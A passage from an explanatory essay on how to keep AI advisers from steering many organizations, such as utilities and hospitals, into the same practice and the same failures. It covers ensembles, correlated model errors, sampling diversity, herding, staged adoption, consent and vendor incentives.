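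A more open approach is to show users real results and let them decide. In *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018), each user sees the choices and results of a set of earlier users. The adviser chooses these sets in advance, so it can't pick results to suit its purpose. Early users form separate groups that don't see each other's results, like the four groups of hospitals that tested a triage rule, and later users see results from several groups. This approach requires less elaborate reasoning from users.

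The approach can also accommodate differences between users. In *Bayesian Exploration with Heterogeneous Agents*, Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2019) designed policies that learn the best recommendation for each type of user. In one version, the adviser asks about a user's type, for example in a survey, only after making its recommendation, so the user has nothing to gain by lying.

At least one company has explored in this way. Kremer and colleagues report that the president of Waze, a navigation app, admitted that the app sometimes sends a driver down a route because it has no information about that route. Waze has to do this sparingly to avoid losing users.

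### Several models, separately or as an ensemble

A trade association could give different utilities different AI models, or combine several models into an ensemble and give all the utilities the ensemble's answer. Separate models may break the first link. An ensemble acts on the fourth link by making the shared recommendation less likely to be wrong. Both approaches depend on the models making different mistakes.

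*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proved a limit on ensembles that resembles the risk floor for simulated traders. If every pair of models is equally correlated, adding models brings the chance of error down to a fixed level, not necessarily to zero. Recent tests suggest that this level can be high:

- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unknown quantities. If 15 models had independent errors, averaging their answers would divide the typical error by 3.87. In two comparisons with 15 models, averaging divided the part of the error that each model repeats from run to run by only 1.00 and 1.04.
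- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions at least one model knew the answer, but the vote had no way to tell which one. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.
- *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) is more encouraging. Across 500 calculation problems, the correlation between two models' successes and failures ranged from about 0.38 to 0.65, so a combination might catch some errors, although the benchmark's authors inferred this from the correlations.

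Weak models can also outvote a strong one, so the legal test doesn't show that combining several equally good models would be useless.

It is also unclear whether choosing models from different companies helps. The study of rough estimates found no clear sign that models from the same family made more similar errors, but Kim and colleagues, who tested far more models, found that models from the same company did. *Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) found that models from two companies recommended different brands but overlooked the same lesser-known ones. Similarly, two advisers might recommend different well-known ways to find leaks and both miss a better one from a small supplier.

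*Monoculture Robust Learning*, by Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, works out what a developer can guarantee with a single set of training data. It covers models that give yes-or-no answers. Let q be the chance that one training run produces a model that gets a particular case wrong. Let ρ be the chance that different training data would change the answer on that case, if the random choices made during training stayed the same. If q is below one half, and the developer trains k models on the same data with new random choices each time, the chance that all k are wrong is at most

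(2q + √ρ)^k.

This holds for at least a fraction 1 − √ρ of the data sets the developer might have drawn. If q is 10% and ρ is 1%, the chance that four models are all wrong is at most 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%, for at least 90% of data sets. For the rest there is no guarantee, so all four models may fail together.

Repeated training cannot make up for missing data. In the earlier hiring example, the shared sample had a 37% chance of including nobody from a small group of well-qualified people. Lowering that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and lowering it to 0.01% takes about 9.2 times as much. Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models without independent data gives "false security".

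They also suggest a less demanding step, which is to split a fixed amount of data in half and train a separate model on each half. This often leads to fewer joint failures than training one model on all the data and using it twice, though each model may be slightly less accurate. They leave AI models that write text for future work, so the guarantees do not yet apply to the kind of adviser that recommends triage rules.

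### Different words or different ideas

A developer can also get more varied answers out of one model. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the sameness to the people who rate answers during training. When two answers were equally correct, raters tended to prefer the more typical one. Training on these ratings makes the model favor typical answers even more, in effect raising each answer's original probability to a power greater than one.

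For example, suppose that three triage rules are equally good and that a model suggests them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time before training. If training raises these probabilities to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to 100%, they become about 92%, 7% and 1%. Training then removes most of the variety in a case where keeping it would do little or no harm to the quality of the advice, because the options are about equally good.

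Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model for several answers along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those produced by asking for one at a time. The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared a prompt that asked for all the answers with one that also asked for their probabilities. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 90% of the possible answers without the request for probabilities and 84% with it. With a small Llama model, the two prompts did about equally well.

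Whether the extra variety is useful depends on what varies. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* sorted ideas for fitness products by the kind of fitness they served, the psychological need they met and the form of the product. Judging by wording alone would have been misleading. Two people's advice to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors and an app.

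The researchers compared 99 people with 99 separate AI sessions, each of which produced ten ideas. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the three features, while GPT-4o's covered only 89. When each session took on the persona of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician, GPT-4o also reached 208. Personas of famous fitness entrepreneurs raised the figure only to 164. Making the model's output more random did not close the gap. The first ideas in each session were even more alike with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so such methods may be becoming more necessary.

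These experiments show that the variety can be real, at least for product ideas. A triage rule from a model playing a retired politician would also be different, but it would have no particular connection to the hospital that receives it. Using the hospital's own circumstances in place of the persona would probably be better. *Exploration vs. Fixation* proposes a similar approach for creative work, using people's goals and preferences to keep their ideas different, but did not test it.

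Sampling methods break the first link only if the answers differ in ways that affect how organizations fare in a shock. A developer could check this with simulated outbreaks or freezes.

### How many others got the same advice

Managers who get a recommendation usually can't tell whether it went to three other organizations or three thousand. If they knew, some might check it more carefully or choose another option, which would weaken the second link. They would also know that their neighbors' agreement is not independent confirmation.

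However, a number on its own could make matters worse. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), AI agents that saw how often others had recommended each option moved away from their own independent judgments. They moved about nine times as far as people had in an earlier experiment with song downloads when exposure to the counts was weaker, and about four times as far when it was stronger, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differed. Models that reason before answering moved much less than the others. If a utility's own AI agent reads that 58 others are using method A, it may become more likely to choose A too.

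People can also overreact to published figures. Kremer and colleagues describe an Israeli court order that made the government reveal public hospitals' results for liver transplants in children. The figures were far from statistically significant, but parents overwhelmingly chose to go abroad, and the operations in Israel almost stopped.

A more useful notice would describe the evidence along with the number of users. A utility might read that 58 others received the same advice, and that the advice is based on two trials, both in warm climates. Nobody seems to have tested notices like this on organizations. They would be easy to display but hard to make accurate, because an adviser often can't trace which evidence its recommendation came from.

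### Adopting more slowly

Organizations can protect themselves even if the adviser recommends the same practice to all of them. They can make their own plan before consulting the adviser, adopt the recommended practice in stages, and track the results.

Suppose the 60 utilities are using an old method and the adviser recommends a new one that succeeds 4 percentage points more often. If 15 of them switch each year, the last group switches three years after the first. The delay means 3.6 fewer expected successes in total (0.04 for each of the 45, 30 and 15 utilities still waiting in the first three years). If the new method has a flaw that shows within a year, it affects 15 utilities instead of 60. Staging therefore gives local correction, the fifth link, time to work. If a lottery decides who goes first, the rollout also works as an experiment.

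Staging gives little protection against rare shocks. If a hard freeze comes once in 20 years on average, the chance of one during the three-year rollout is only 14%. After that, all 60 utilities use the new method, and a flaw in it would affect them all. A permanent split between two methods costs more in the long run but never leaves every utility exposed to the same flaw.

When each organization makes a first judgment without AI, it creates a record of what its own evidence suggested. The adviser could pool these records, much as pooling the trial results would have prevented most wrong cascades. But an organization may abandon its first judgment once it discusses the decision with the AI. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote down their own idea and then refined it with an AI model. Their ideas became less diverse when the AI made suggestions or led the process, but not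 when it asked questions. Although this was an exploratory analysis of an experiment on ideas, not practices, it suggests that an adviser could help a manager test a plan by asking about its weak points before offering an alternative.

The third step is to judge practices by recent outcomes instead of popularity. In Almirall and Tucci's simulations, practices stayed popular right after a complete disruption had changed their value. Outcomes can reveal such a change, but a single organization often has too few cases to detect it, as happened with surgical checklists in Ontario. Someone has to collect results from many organizations, define failure the same way for all of them, and include those that ignored the advice.

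### Consent, bad practices, standards and vendors

**Consent.** A utility that receives B may deserve to know that the adviser rates A higher, and to refuse B. The theory seems to rule this out. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) explains that an adviser that offers no payments can create incentives only through what it communicates, so it should not fully reveal earlier users' results. *Do you trust recommendations?* (2018), a Toulouse School of Economics interview with Hörner, describes such systems as "better for everyone collectively, even when they put more strain on some individuals".

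The best reply is to be open and accept a somewhat smaller benefit. In these models, users know the adviser's policy and lack only the earlier results, so the 60 utilities could vote on the policy before any of them knows which method it will get. Each could also keep the right to refuse. If a third of the 18 utilities advised to use B refused, 12 would still use it and A's share would be 80%. The utilities could also compensate those that accept B. A payment worth 4% of the value of a success would make A and B equally attractive on average. Kremer and colleagues show that an adviser with limited money should spend all of it on the second user in line, who is hardest to persuade.

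This reply is weaker for hospitals, because patients bear the risk of a triage rule and usually can't refuse it. Deliberately splitting hospitals between two rules seems defensible only when experts are truly unsure which is better. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that considerations of agency do not settle the wider debate, since some favor a single algorithm and others favor several.

Random variety gives some organizations worse practices than they would have chosen. The concentration penalty limits this automatically. A's share reaches 100% when its advantage is twice L, so with an L of 0.05, the adviser never recommends a method it believes is more than 10 percentage points worse. But the adviser's estimates can be wrong. If B's true success rate is 45%, the split causes about three fewer successes a year until someone notices. The adviser should therefore assign options by local fit where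 it can, use a lottery only for near-ties, and stop recommending an option when its results are clearly poor.

**Standards and proven treatments.** Some practices should be uniform. Neighboring utilities need compatible pipe fittings so their crews can share equipment in an emergency, and an adviser should tell every hospital to clean the skin before inserting a catheter. L should be zero in such cases. Variety is worthwhile when the options seem about equally good, the evidence is limited, and organizations don't need to make the same choice. Even a well-supported practice can have a hidden weakness, but monitoring its results is a better safeguard than giving some patients a treatment known to be worse.

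A company that sells AI advice has little reason to keep its customers from failing together, because everyone shares the benefit. In the example, the split lowers the average success rate from 62% to 60.8%. A rival that recommended A to everyone would look better in most years and could win over the 18 utilities using B.

Kremer and colleagues argue that the interests of a company such as TripAdvisor are close to the public's, because it earns money by attracting many visitors and attracts them by serving the average user well. That gives it a reason to explore, since it can use what it learns to improve later recommendations, but it doesn't give it a reason to pay for protection against a rare joint failure. A buyer that would bear the losses from such a failure would have a reason to pay. A national regulator or an association of all 60 utilities could set L in its contract with the vendor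 and require reports on how concentrated the recommendations are.

### Matching the design to the situation

| Situation | What to try first | Evidence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best practice depends on local conditions | Local questions and a menu | Simulations | Staff can't judge what fits |
| Two options are nearly equal and may have hidden flaws | A concentration penalty, with consent | Arithmetic and one traffic trial | Both options share the flaw |
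| A promising option has few results | A small share of users try it, with results reported back | Theorems | Users compare notes or lose trust |
| Models often make different mistakes | Several models or an ensemble | Theorems and tests of models | The models share the important mistakes |
| Many answers are acceptable and mistakes are cheap | Sampling methods or personas | Tests of models | Only the wording varies |
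| Users mistake agreement for evidence | Notices about the sources behind the advice | No direct test; a warning from experiments with AI agents | Counts encourage herding |
| Problems show within months | Staged adoption and outcome tracking | Reasoning and simulations | The shock comes after everyone has adopted |
| Practices must match, or one is clearly best | The same advice for everyone, with outcome tracking | Depends on the practice | A hidden weakness affects everyone |
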